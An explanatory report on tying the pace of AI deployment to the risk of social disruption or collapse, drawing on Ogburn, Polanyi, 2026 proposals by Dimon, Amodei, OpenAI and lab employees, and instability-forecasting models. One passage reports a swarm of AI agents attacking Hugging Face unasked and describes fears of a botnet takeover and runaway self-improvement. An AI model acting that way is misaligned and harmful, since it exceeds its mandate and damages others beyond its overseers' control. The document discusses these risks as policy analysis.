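# Tying the speed of AI deployment to the risk of social collapse

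## What does it mean to tie the speed of AI deployment to a risk of collapse?

A risk-based limit on the speed of artificial intelligence (AI) deployment is a rule under which a government, or a company acting on its own, slows the introduction of AI systems when the estimated chance that they will cause social order to break down passes a set level. The rule can apply even when the systems work well, because the worry is that they will spread faster than workers and public institutions can cope with.

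In a hypothetical country with 300,000 insurance claims handlers, a company finishes training a system that can do the work of 240,000 of them at a tenth of the cost. (The figures are invented.) In an ordinary year, 60,000 handlers retire or move to other work. If insurers install the system over four years, they can shrink their claims departments just by not replacing the people who leave. If they install it in one year, they must dismiss 180,000 people, who all have the same skills and will be looking for work in the same months. The technology and the final number of jobs are the same either way. The case for limiting the speed of deployment depends on the claim that speed alone can do serious damage.

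### What such a rule has to contain

A workable rule has five parts: a harm, an estimate of its probability, a threshold, an action that slows deployment, and a body that decides. For the claims handlers, the rule might be that if an expert panel puts the chance that 100,000 former handlers will still be out of work in two years above 10 percent, the labour minister must limit insurers to automating 60,000 posts a year until the estimate falls back below that level.

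The harm must be specific enough that people who disagreed about the forecast can later agree on whether it came true. "Chaos in the labour market" is too vague. The estimate needs a period as well as a probability, since a 10 percent chance within two years is far more urgent than a 10 percent chance within twenty. The threshold is the amount of risk a society is willing to bear, which labour statistics cannot determine. The action must specify what slows and by how much. The rule is only a warning unless somebody has the legal power to impose the limit and to lift it again.

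The rule permits the highest speed of spread, *v*, at which the probability of the harm, *p(v)*, stays at or below the threshold, *p\**. This makes sense only on the unstated assumption that *p(v)* falls when *v* falls. For the claims handlers it does, because at 60,000 posts a year nobody loses a job. For other harms it may not. If a few thousand users of a system were enough to flood a country with forged identity papers, slower spread among everyone else would do little to prevent it.

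Some rules use an indicator, a measured quantity such as the unemployment rate among claims handlers, instead of a probability. Indicators are easier to agree on than forecasts, but unemployment figures rise only after layoffs have begun. A trigger links a named action to an estimate or indicator crossing a threshold. A fixed waiting period, a required delay between training a model and putting it to a given use, needs neither a forecast nor an indicator, but it slows harmless systems as much as dangerous ones.

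### What exactly slows down

Capability development is the research and training that make AI systems able to do more, whether or not anyone releases them. Deployment is making a system available for use, inside a company or to customers. Adoption is people and firms deciding to use it, and that use spreading through the economy.

Capability, deployment and adoption can change separately. The developer of the claims system could spend a year training much better successors and release none of them, which would raise capability quickly but leave deployment and adoption unchanged. The next year it could stop training and offer the finished system in thirty more countries where insurers are slow to sign. Deployment would rise sharply, while capability stayed flat and adoption barely rose. If a court then ruled that insurers may rely on automated decisions, firms that had held unused licences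 for two years could switch over their claims departments within months. Adoption would surge, although the developer had neither trained nor released anything new.

Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate of any of these without stopping it, so anyone calling for pacing needs to specify which one. Neither a cap on the computing power used in training nor a ban on new releases would have limited the surge after the court ruling. The minister's limit of 60,000 posts a year restricts adoption directly. Limits on deployment protect the claims handlers only indirectly, by preventing insurers from getting the system.

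### Disruption and collapse

Social disruption is large, harmful and possibly temporary upheaval that institutions survive. Social collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of a society's ability to keep order, provide essentials and govern itself. Laying off 180,000 claims handlers would be disruption, even if it led to some rioting.

In late 1811, skilled English weavers who called themselves followers of General Ludd began to riot, smashing the automated looms that were driving them out of business. Within about three months they had destroyed 1,100 machines, the philosopher Peter French writes in his foreword to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert. The government made machine-breaking a capital crime and sent in the army. The authorities hanged at least 24 Luddites and transported another 44 to Australia.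 The new looms impoverished the weavers, but the British state kept making laws and brutally enforcing them.

Russia in the 1990s is harder to classify. In his foreword to the 2001 edition of Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economist Joseph Stiglitz writes that the economy shrank by almost half and that poverty rose from 2 percent of the population to nearly 50 percent. He blames the speed and manner of the market reforms, which he says destroyed old safety nets before anyone had built new ones. The Soviet Union had only just broken up, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the damage came from the speed of the reforms. Russia's experience does show that a country can keep a government even after declining so far that it cannot pay its pensioners.

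A rule tied to disruption can be based on many past episodes of mass job loss, and it would probably limit deployment fairly often. Collapse is far rarer, and forecasters do not share a definition of it, so estimating its risk depends much more on judgement. In practice, the people running a collapse rule would probably spend most of their time watching for signs of disruption, because disruption is one way a collapse might begin.

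### Where the idea comes from

William Ogburn, a sociologist at Columbia University, gave the classic description of the mismatch between machines and institutions in *Social Change* (1922). Material culture, his term for tools, factories, houses and goods, usually changes before adaptive culture, his term for the laws, customs and institutions people use to handle those things. He called the delay cultural lag. While it lasts, people live under old arrangements that fit the new conditions badly.

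Ogburn's simplest case is the American forests. Cutting at will made sense when settlers were few and trees plentiful, but people kept doing it after population and industry had grown and loggers had stripped the Great Lakes region. Ogburn thinks the country needed a conservation policy from roughly the 1870s and dates a real one to no earlier than 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century. Some of the causes he gives for such delays are mundane, such as most state legislatures meeting only every two years. Others are political. For example, factory workers needed compensation for industrial accidents, but the laws had to come from legislatures that also represented everybody else. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, and the American states took decades to follow.

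Ogburn expected lags to accumulate because material change was accelerating, and he thought it conceivable that they would pile up until a revolution cleared many of them away at once. This is the closest he comes to linking the speed of technology with a breakdown. He proposed speeding up adjustment rather than slowing invention, and he called the hope of steering social evolution at will "a grandiose dream".

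Critics attacked the concept as subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of why it lasted anyway. Records show when forest policy changed, but the length of the lag also depends on when the policy should have changed, which is Ogburn's opinion. Anyone who estimates that AI is moving too fast for a society has to make the same sort of judgement.

The economic historian Polanyi argued for slowing the change itself. He held that the rate of change often matters as much as its direction, and that a society frequently can't influence the direction but may well be able to influence the rate. His evidence is the enclosure of English farmland under the Tudors and early Stuarts. Landlords hedged in open fields and commons, and many converted ploughland to sheep pasture, which employed far fewer people. Polanyi concedes most of the economic case for enclosure, including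 that enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land and that the wool trade led to the cotton industry. But villages emptied and their inhabitants turned to begging and theft. The Crown resisted enclosure from the 1490s to the 1640s, and Polanyi credits it with slowing the process until it became "socially bearable".

In his view, the outcome depended on the rate of change compared with the rate of adjustment. Suppose a change destroys *L* livelihoods a year and people find *N* new ones. As long as *L* is larger than *N*, the number of stranded people grows by *L − N* every year. Under the insurers' one-year plan, *L* is 240,000 and *N*, counting retirements, is 60,000, so 180,000 people are stranded after a year, and the last of them waits three more years. If *L* were 60,000, nobody would have to wait. *N* is a crude measure of adaptation capacity, the amount of change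 per year that people and institutions can absorb without lasting harm.

The algebra is not Polanyi's, and it leaves out the lasting damage he feared most. If *N* drops when too many people are stranded at once, the backlog may never clear. Polanyi also argued that when the immediate effect of a change is harmful, one must treat the final effect as harmful until somebody shows otherwise.

Polanyi reports that nineteenth-century historians thought the Crown's laws against enclosure did not work. One of them, Gairdner, took their constant re-enactment as proof. Enclosers got their own servants sworn onto juries, and a landlord could sometimes escape the penalty by ploughing a single furrow across his pasture. An insurer could evade a limit on AI deployment in a similar way by keeping one employee to click "approve". Polanyi answers that a law which fails to stop a trend may still slow it. That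 is logically right, but his account is more persuasive on why the rate of change matters than on whether a government can control it. He gives no figures for the pace of enclosure to show that it went more slowly than it otherwise would have, and he even grants that the laws never seem to have obstructed it seriously. The Crown also gave relief to the victims, so if policy did save England from worse, relief may deserve more of the credit than delay.

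The enclosure case is also difficult to apply to AI because Tudor England, unlike the economies now adopting AI, did not have a market economy. Polanyi says that only in a market economy can one take it for granted that new work will make up for lost work. But he did not think markets made speed harmless. He describes the Industrial Revolution, which brought the market economy with it, as a far greater dislocation than enclosure.

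Even a government that can control the rate has to know when to do so. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, wrote that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them while they can still change it. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough. By the time they do, other people have arranged their lives and businesses around the technology, and, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, groups with an interest in keeping it stand in the way. Before the claims system goes on sale, nobody can say how many handlers will find other work. Two years later, the numbers are known, but the insurers have closed their claims departments and the experienced staff have scattered.

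Slow deployment is one response to Collingridge's dilemma, because it gives people more time to learn about a technology's effects while they can still reverse the decision to use it. A complete freeze is a poor response, because much of the knowledge about social effects comes only from use. A labour ministry would learn far more from a trial with a tenth of the insurers than from a system left unused for three years.

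Lawyers call the gap between technology and institutions the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of a book that Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, edited with colleagues. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant argues that the gap is widening because technology is accelerating while the law, if anything, is slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, regulations become rigid and courts move slowly. Obsolete rules then govern some problems, while others get no meaningful oversight. Andrew Askland's introduction to the book gives the example of privacy rules, which regulators write for a technology as it exists at the time, but the technology soon changes so much that the wording no longer covers it.

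The "pacing problem" is a complaint that law moves too slowly, whereas pacing AI means holding back the technology or its spread, so the two are easy to confuse. Marchant, like Ogburn, wants to improve the institutions, in his case with new legal tools. Anyone who would rather slow deployment has to explain why faster adjustment would not be enough. In the claims case, one plausible explanation is that retraining takes years, even if a parliament can vote the money for it in a week.

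### Time for safety research and time for society

People who argue for slowing AI often want both more technical safety research and more time for society to adjust. Safety researchers try to establish whether a system does what its developers intend and whether people can stop it when it does not. A system can fail in that way in the laboratory, before any customer has seen it, so time for their work has to come mainly from slower capability development or from limits on how developers use new models internally. The system that takes the claims handlers' jobs, by contrast, works as intended, and making it more reliable would help the developer sell it.

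So a measure that serves one purpose can do nothing for the other. Insurers could keep installing the existing system as fast as they liked during a pause in training, and the developer could keep training something far more dangerous under a cap on the number of jobs automated. The decision to lift each limit would also depend on different evidence. Researchers can lift a safety pause when they are satisfied with their tests of the model, but a labour minister would need to know whether the people it displaced have found work, which can't be learned from testing a model.

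A delayed release can serve both purposes for a while if testers examine the system while insurers and unions prepare for it. But testing and preparation may take very different amounts of time. Testers might finish in three months, while the insurers' one-year plan still leaves 180,000 people to find new work, which takes years.

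## Who has proposed slowing AI so that society can keep up?

Since 2023, a banker, a newspaper group, hundreds of economists and AI researchers, and the heads of AI companies have warned that AI is arriving faster than society can deal with it. None of the proposals below ties the speed of deployment to a stated probability of social collapse. Many name a harm and an action but give no estimate or threshold linking them. The most detailed proposals come from people who run AI companies and mainly concern capability development.

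### Slowing the loss of jobs

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, argued for slower adoption at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said that if driverless trucks replaced the country's roughly two million commercial truck drivers all at once, people earning $150,000 a year might find that their next jobs paid $25,000, and there would be civil unrest. On those figures, the drivers would lose a total of $250 billion a year in wages. Dimon proposed to "phase it in", according to Computer Weekly's *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to ‘save society’*.

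JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon wants governments and companies to plan retraining, relocation and income support now, and wants governments to give companies incentives to deploy AI more slowly. Fore reported in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people* (2026) that he would accept government limits on mass layoffs if that were necessary to "save society". Computer Weekly reports that he used "save society" about income assistance, early retirement and retraining, so his support for a ban may be weaker than Fore's headline suggests.

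A ban on mass layoffs would also do less than a phase-in. A haulage company that could not dismiss its drivers could still buy driverless trucks and stop hiring, so the ban would protect current drivers but not the young people who would have joined them.

Dimon did not say how long the phase-in should last. A ten-year phase-in would put 200,000 drivers out of work each year, and a twenty-year one would put 100,000 out of work each year. Whether either is slow enough depends on how many drivers retire or find comparable jobs in a normal year. In February 2026 he told investors that he wasn't predicting a problem, but that it was time to think about what to do if one came, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement*.

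Dimon's own bank, JPMorgan, is not slowing down. It has a language model that 150,000 people use every week, and he expects it to employ fewer people in five years. Competition helps explain this. Dimon also said at Davos that a bank that falls behind on AI will lose, so a bank that phased it in alone would lose business to its competitors, whereas a legal limit would bind them all. But his offer commits JPMorgan to nothing until a government imposes such a limit.

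Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed milder ways to slow job loss. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that policy can give society time to work out what people will do in a world of very capable AI. He suggests tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, training grants, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. He also wants governments to track job displacement much more closely. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, perhaps paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

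He is willing to accept the inefficiency because he expects AI's productivity gains to offset it. The incentives might have to be very large, though. If an insurer can cut the cost of a claims handler by 90 percent by using AI, a tax break much smaller than that saving would not persuade it to keep the handler.

In the same essay, Amodei says the government should be able to block dangerous models, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those risks. He does not include mass job loss as a reason to block a model. He wants faster adoption for some uses, and worries that drug regulators will hold up the medicines that AI helps to discover.

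*Please Look Up*, by the newsletter writer saanyaojha, reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement titled *We Must Act Now* in July 2026. They warned of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a fraction of the time. Among other policies, they called for encouraging AI that complements workers. This would change the kind of AI that firms adopt, so it could reduce job loss even without slowing adoption.

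### Expanding support instead

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has proposed, among other ideas, a safety net that expands automatically when disruption from AI crosses thresholds set in advance, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*. The job-loss plans above have no such trigger. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists cash, training and wage insurance among the forms of support. The proposal appears in a 13-page paper on industrial policy that OpenAI published on 6 April 2026. Fortune (2026) described the paper as an attempt to start a conversation about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans.

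So the trigger would help people who lose their jobs, but it would not slow AI. The same list includes expanding the power grid faster and making AI affordable and widely available, as essential infrastructure. Both would probably speed up adoption.

Polanyi compared the rate of change with the rate of adjustment. OpenAI tries to speed up adjustment without slowing the change. Training may help people find new work sooner, and wage insurance makes it easier to accept a worse-paid job. Cash makes the wait for work bearable but doesn't necessarily shorten it.

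Slower adoption can make it easier to fund support for displaced workers. In Dimon's truck driver example, suppose wage insurance paid each displaced driver half of the lost $125,000 a year for two years. If all two million drivers lost their jobs at once, this would cost $125 billion a year for two years. If trucking companies phased in the new vehicles evenly over ten years, no more than 400,000 drivers would be claiming at any time, and the annual cost would peak at $25 billion. The total would still be $250 billion, less whatever the government saved on drivers who retired before losing their jobs, but a country that could not raise $125 billion in a year might manage $25 billion.

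An automatic safety net also has to exist before the layoffs begin. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged many of the paper's proposals politically implausible for now, and viable only if AI caused disruption severe enough to scramble American political coalitions. If that is right, Congress would be willing to pass the safety net only after the disruption that should have triggered it.

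Fortune reported that many readers also doubted OpenAI's motives. A company that sells AI has an obvious reason to prefer bigger safety nets to slower sales. The paper's omissions therefore deserve close scrutiny, but an effective safety net would be worth having no matter who proposed it.

### A speed limit for the economy

One argument from 2023 for a specific speed of AI deployment is based on an adaptive limit, the maximum rate at which an economy can absorb new technology. Because prices and contracts take time to change and people take time to retrain, the argument goes, technology that arrives faster than this limit generally adds risk but no benefit. On this view, the economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock the size of ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4, its next major model, within months. By the same reasoning, society would have gained just as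 much if OpenAI had waited until some time between 2028 and 2033.

The figure of five to ten years comes from a list of rough durations. Students spend three to six years at university, workers change jobs every five to ten years, big government projects take two to ten years, and companies can survive for five to ten years in an economy that no longer suits them. The list makes it plausible that adjustment takes years rather than weeks, but no step turns it into a single figure.

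The job-change figure could even support a much shorter period. If workers change jobs every five to ten years, 10 to 20 percent do so each year. Under the argument's assumptions, ChatGPT would reallocate about 10 percent of labour, so ordinary turnover could in principle cover the whole shift within a year. In practice it would be harder, since the people who change jobs in a normal year are mostly not the people whose jobs are disappearing. But if the same inputs allow one year or ten, a government can't use them to decide where to set the limit.

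The claim that exceeding the limit brings no benefit is even weaker. A programmer can use a better model the day it comes out, long before wages and prices have settled. Defenders of the limit can reply that most people adopt new tools far more slowly than programmers do. That is probably true, but it undermines the case for delaying releases. If firms take years to reorganise and dismiss staff, as those defenders assume, a new model can't cause mass unemployment within three months of its release.

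Society doesn't need a separate five to ten years to adjust to each new model. A company that starts late can go straight to the newest system, much as some developing countries skipped landlines for mobile phones. On the argument's own figures, GPT-4 would reallocate 4 percent of labour on top of ChatGPT's 10 percent. That makes one adjustment of 14 percent over roughly the same years, which is worse than 10 percent but much less disruptive than two adjustments in a row.

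The early job figures were also small. Fore cites a count by the recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of 55,000 job cuts due to AI in 2025. By comparison, a shift affecting a tenth of the American workforce, or roughly 16 million people, would affect 1.6 million a year even if it were spread evenly over ten years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the count misses vacancies that employers never fill and workers whose jobs change without a layoff. The count was also rising fast, and 2025 alone accounted for more than three quarters of the cuts since 2023. Still, the arrival of GPT-4 three months after ChatGPT did not produce anything like the shock the argument anticipated.

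The proposed remedy would cap growth in the computing power used for training at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. That is about 58 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Under this cap, GPT-4 would have come out in March 2029. But the shock to jobs comes from adoption, and a cap on training does not limit the adoption of existing models.

### When the feared harm is collapse itself

Two Japanese companies have warned of something worse than the civil unrest Dimon describes, which is disruption that a government could survive. In April 2024, NTT, Japan's largest telecommunications company, and Yomiuri Shimbun Group Holdings, which owns the country's biggest newspaper, called for quick legislation to restrain generative AI. They wrote that in the worst case, "democracy and social order could collapse, resulting in wars", according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's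 *'Social Order Could Collapse' in AI Era, Two Top Japan Companies Say*.

They worried less about jobs than about AI's effect on public life. They argued, without giving specifics, that AI tools had already begun to damage human dignity because designers sometimes build them to seize people's attention without regard to morals or accuracy. Yomiuri had a commercial interest in the matter, since newspapers compete for that attention.

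The manifesto describes a harm close to social collapse as a worst case, but doesn't give its probability. Readers could agree that it is possible whether they put the chance at one in ten or one in a million.

NTT and Yomiuri wanted laws to protect elections and national security from abuse of generative AI. Such laws restrict particular uses and need not change how fast AI spreads. Restricting uses may address this harm better than slowing AI's spread, since a single group with one copy of a model could flood an election with fake recordings.

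### Slowing capability development

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about a different danger. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing the development of the most capable models. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,200, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

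The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter contains no call for a stop or a pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed while saying he did not know whether or when slower development would be necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI blogger thezvi thinks this restraint allowed people with very different views of the risk to sign. The restraint also means that the letter contains no estimate or threshold.

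The letter's signatories wrote that society, along with industry and government, might need to "buy time" to address emerging risks and strengthen oversight. One reason Anthropic gave for endorsing the letter was that society needs to prepare. Neither Anthropic nor the signatories specified what society should prepare or how anyone would know when it had finished.

The American government had already held back some releases by then. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. So a government can slow deployment, at least for a few weeks, but this one acted because of what the models could do rather than how many people they might put out of work.

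Amodei went further than the letter in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for companies to slow the improvement of their models now, for two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to control the results. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

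He thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. With today's models, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The time would go to better operations, alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and testing, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. He also favours tying the pace to what a model can do and how safe it has proved to be. Under one possible checkpoint system, a model that reached a defined level of capability could not advance or be deployed without evidence of specific safety properties.

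Amodei includes serious economic disruption among AI's risks, but the three steps of his plan are all about the safety of the models: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination among governments. He asks for much less to help society adjust. He wants the public to have a say in how people use AI, and he expects slower development to leave more time for that debate.

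On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. For the speed limit, he suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. For pacing, the law would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency would set the levels, and Amodei doesn't propose any himself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards.

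He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a stricter limit. Their bill would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. It would not stop ordinary automation either.

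Amodei also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, since the risk depends on what developers and societies do. This view is compatible with rules based on a risk estimate, because such rules also assume that people can change the risk. Forecasters should therefore give conditional estimates, such as the chance of a breakdown if insurers automate in one year and the chance if they take four.

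Making models safer would do little to help the claims handlers, and slower capability development might even speed up adoption, partly because buyers would have less reason to wait for the next version. Thezvi favours moving resources from raw capabilities to safety work, and expects AI to spread and sell more as a result.

### Which parts each proposal supplies

| Proposal | Harm | Estimate or indicator | Threshold | Action | Who decides |
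|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimon | Civil unrest after mass layoffs | None | None | Phase in adoption, limit layoffs, retrain workers | Government with business |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Lasting job loss | Better tracking of displacement | None | Incentives to keep staff, wage insurance, income support | Government |
| OpenAI | Disruption from AI | Measures of disruption | Set in advance | Expand support, with no slowing | Automatic once in force |
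| Adaptive limit | Economic shocks and other risks | Five to ten years to adjust | Growth of 58 percent a year in training compute | Cap training compute | Unspecified |
| NTT and Yomiuri | Collapse of democracy and social order | None | None | Laws on elections and security | Japan's lawmakers |
| Employees' letter | Loss of control over AI | None | None | Develop tools for pacing capability development | US government with other countries |
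| Amodei, September 2026 | Loss of control over AI | Capability and demonstrated safety | Capability checkpoints, as one possibility | Slow capability development | Companies and governments |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Loss of control and misuse | Tests of capability and safety | For an agency to set | Block training or deployment | A qualified agency |

Amodei's November outline is the closest in form to a full pacing rule, but it protects people from unsafe models, not from the rapid spread of safe ones. To give society time to adjust, a government could combine OpenAI's trigger with Dimon's phase-in. For example, if unemployment among truck drivers passed a set level, the government would license fewer driverless trucks the following year. That rule would respond to disruption only after drivers had lost their jobs. To tie it to the risk of collapse, someone would have to estimate how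 likely unemployment on that scale is to lead to a breakdown of order.

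## Can the risk of social collapse be estimated?

Forecasters can estimate the risk of some kinds of political breakdown, such as civil war, well enough to tell dangerous countries from safer ones, but they can say much less about social collapse. Anyone setting a rule for pacing AI deployment would also need to estimate how much of the risk comes from the speed of deployment, which an ordinary forecast does not provide.

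### What forecasters would have to predict

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Tainter defines collapse as the rapid loss of a significant part of a society's established level of social and political complexity. The level is established if the society has held it, or been building towards it, for more than one or two generations. The loss is rapid if it takes no more than a few decades. Tainter classes slower or milder losses as weakness or decline. The signs of collapse include weaker central control, less specialised work, less trade and a smaller territory under one government.

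This definition suits historians better than forecasters. If a forecaster said in 2026 that a country had a 5 percent chance of collapsing by 2028, and its government then began to lose control, historians might not agree until the 2050s on whether the country had collapsed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse* also quotes Tainter's book for a more practical description, in which the structure that provides services to the population loses its capability or disappears. Forecasters can at least check whether courts sit, pensions arrive and hospitals stay open.

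Past collapses are little help in estimating a probability. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, raises much the same objection to all the usual explanations, including resource shortages, invasions, natural disasters and class conflict. Societies survive most of their shortages, wars and internal conflicts, so blaming a collapse on the last one is cherry-picking. Middleton, in a survey of ancient collapses, adds that people often overlook how resilient the communities were.

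Reasoning from age alone doesn't help much either. The astrophysicist J. R. Gott assumed that people alive today are not living at a special moment in human history, and used the age of the species to estimate, with 95 percent confidence, that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Roman considers this range too wide to be informative, and a labour minister could not base policy on it.

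Researchers who want to test their forecasts therefore choose narrower events, with definitions that they can apply within a year or two.

### A model of political instability

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a model, built for the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force, that forecasts instability two years ahead. Instability here means civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people in total, genocides and mass killings of political opponents, and "adverse regime changes", such as the failure of a democracy or the disintegration of a central government.

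Many of these events fall far short of collapse. The list for 1955 to 2003 includes Somalia, where the central state disappeared, but also France in 1958 and the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982.

To build the model, the team matched each of 117 onsets of instability for which they had usable data with three randomly chosen countries in the same region that had stayed stable. They compared all four countries as they were two years before the onset. They then looked for a small set of variables that separated the countries that became unstable from those that did not, ranked the cases by the resulting score, and chose a cut-off that made the error rates in the two groups as equal as possible. The model classified just over 80 percent of cases correctly.

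The model needed only four variables, and the type of political regime mattered most. In a partial democracy with factionalism, where polarised blocs treat politics as winner-takes-all, the odds of instability were about 37 times those in a full autocracy. Having at least four neighbours with armed conflicts multiplied the odds by 22. High infant mortality multiplied them by almost seven, and state discrimination against a minority nearly doubled them.

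Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model as an analyst would have used it, forecasting each year from 1995 to 2004 with only earlier data. Instability began in 21 countries, and the model had ranked 18 of them in the riskiest fifth two years before. However, the model's predictive power varies substantially over time and peaked in those years, so the test makes it look more accurate than it usually is.

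The missing variables are a bigger problem for a rule about AI. The researchers tried adding income, inequality, inflation, recession and many others, but none made a significant difference. So mass layoffs would change a country's score only if they altered one of the four variables, for example by polarising its politics.

Mass layoffs could still be harmful. Every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted as a full democracy, and full democracies were among the most stable regimes. The data therefore include few cases of a full democracy becoming unstable, and none caused by AI.

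### Why most alarms are false

When an event is rare, even a model with 80 percent accuracy will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that instability begins in 2 percent of country-years, and that a model correctly predicts 80 percent of these onsets but also raises an alarm in 20 percent of the other country-years. In 1,000 country-years, it would predict 16 of the 20 onsets and raise 196 false alarms in the 980 country-years without one. Only 16 of its 212 alarms, or about 7.5 percent, would be correct.

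In general, if *b* is the base rate of the event, *s* the share of events that the model catches and *f* the share of quiet cases in which it raises an alarm, then

P(event | alarm) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The test by Goldstone and colleagues had almost the same result. Their model put 251 country-years in its top fifth, and instability followed in 18 of them, or 7.2 percent.

Collapse is much rarer than instability. If it began in one country-year in 1,000, a model with the same error rates would be right in only about one of every 250 alarms. Even for instability, a model that still caught 80 percent of onsets would have to cut false alarms from 20 percent to 1.6 percent of cases with no onset for half its alarms to be right.

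A ranking can still be useful when most alarms are false. Instability followed in only 3 of the 995 country-years outside the model's top fifth, or 0.3 percent, and the risk in the top fifth was about 24 times as high. A foreign ministry could sensibly send more diplomats to every country in the top fifth. Slowing AI across a whole economy costs far more, and a government that did so after every alarm would usually be doing it when no instability was coming.

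### Forecasting deaths month by month

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts how many people will die in armed conflicts. Its monthly forecasts reach up to three years ahead and use machine learning on data about past violence, social and economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. For 2026, PRIO (2025) forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan. According to PRIO, VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024.

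This record is less impressive than it sounds, because wars tend to continue. Anyone who read the news in 2025 could have put Ukraine on the list for 2026. New conflicts are much harder to forecast. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier VIEWS competition, most models did worse than a simple forecast of no change, and even very sophisticated ones tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. Conflict in a rich, peaceful country destabilised by AI would be an outbreak of this kind.

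The risk is hard to estimate partly because a single predicted death toll doesn't show a small chance of many deaths. The death toll is zero in 87 percent of country-months, so zero is often the best guess even for a country where tension is rising. For their next competition, Hegre and colleagues therefore asked for probability distributions, which can show a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths alongside a 99 percent chance of none. PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, VIEWS' own benchmark model was ahead of all thirteen teams' entries, both for whole countries and for smaller areas.

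VIEWS can also exaggerate how far violence will spread. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) examines the system's forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, which looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only 7 squares had that many.

None of the inputs PRIO lists measures AI adoption, so the 2026 forecasts can't show whether AI is making any of these countries more dangerous.

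### An index of political stress

Structural-demographic theory, which Goldstone proposed before he worked on the instability model, is about pressures that build up over decades. It does not try to predict the events that trigger particular revolts. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, describe its main measure, the Political Stress Indicator or Ψ, as the product of three factors:

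Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) rises when wages fall relative to GDP per person, and when more of the population is urban or in its twenties. Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) rises when too many members of the elite compete for incomes and government posts. State fiscal distress (SFD) is the national debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The index is the product of these three factors, so a 20 percent rise in each raises it by 73 percent.

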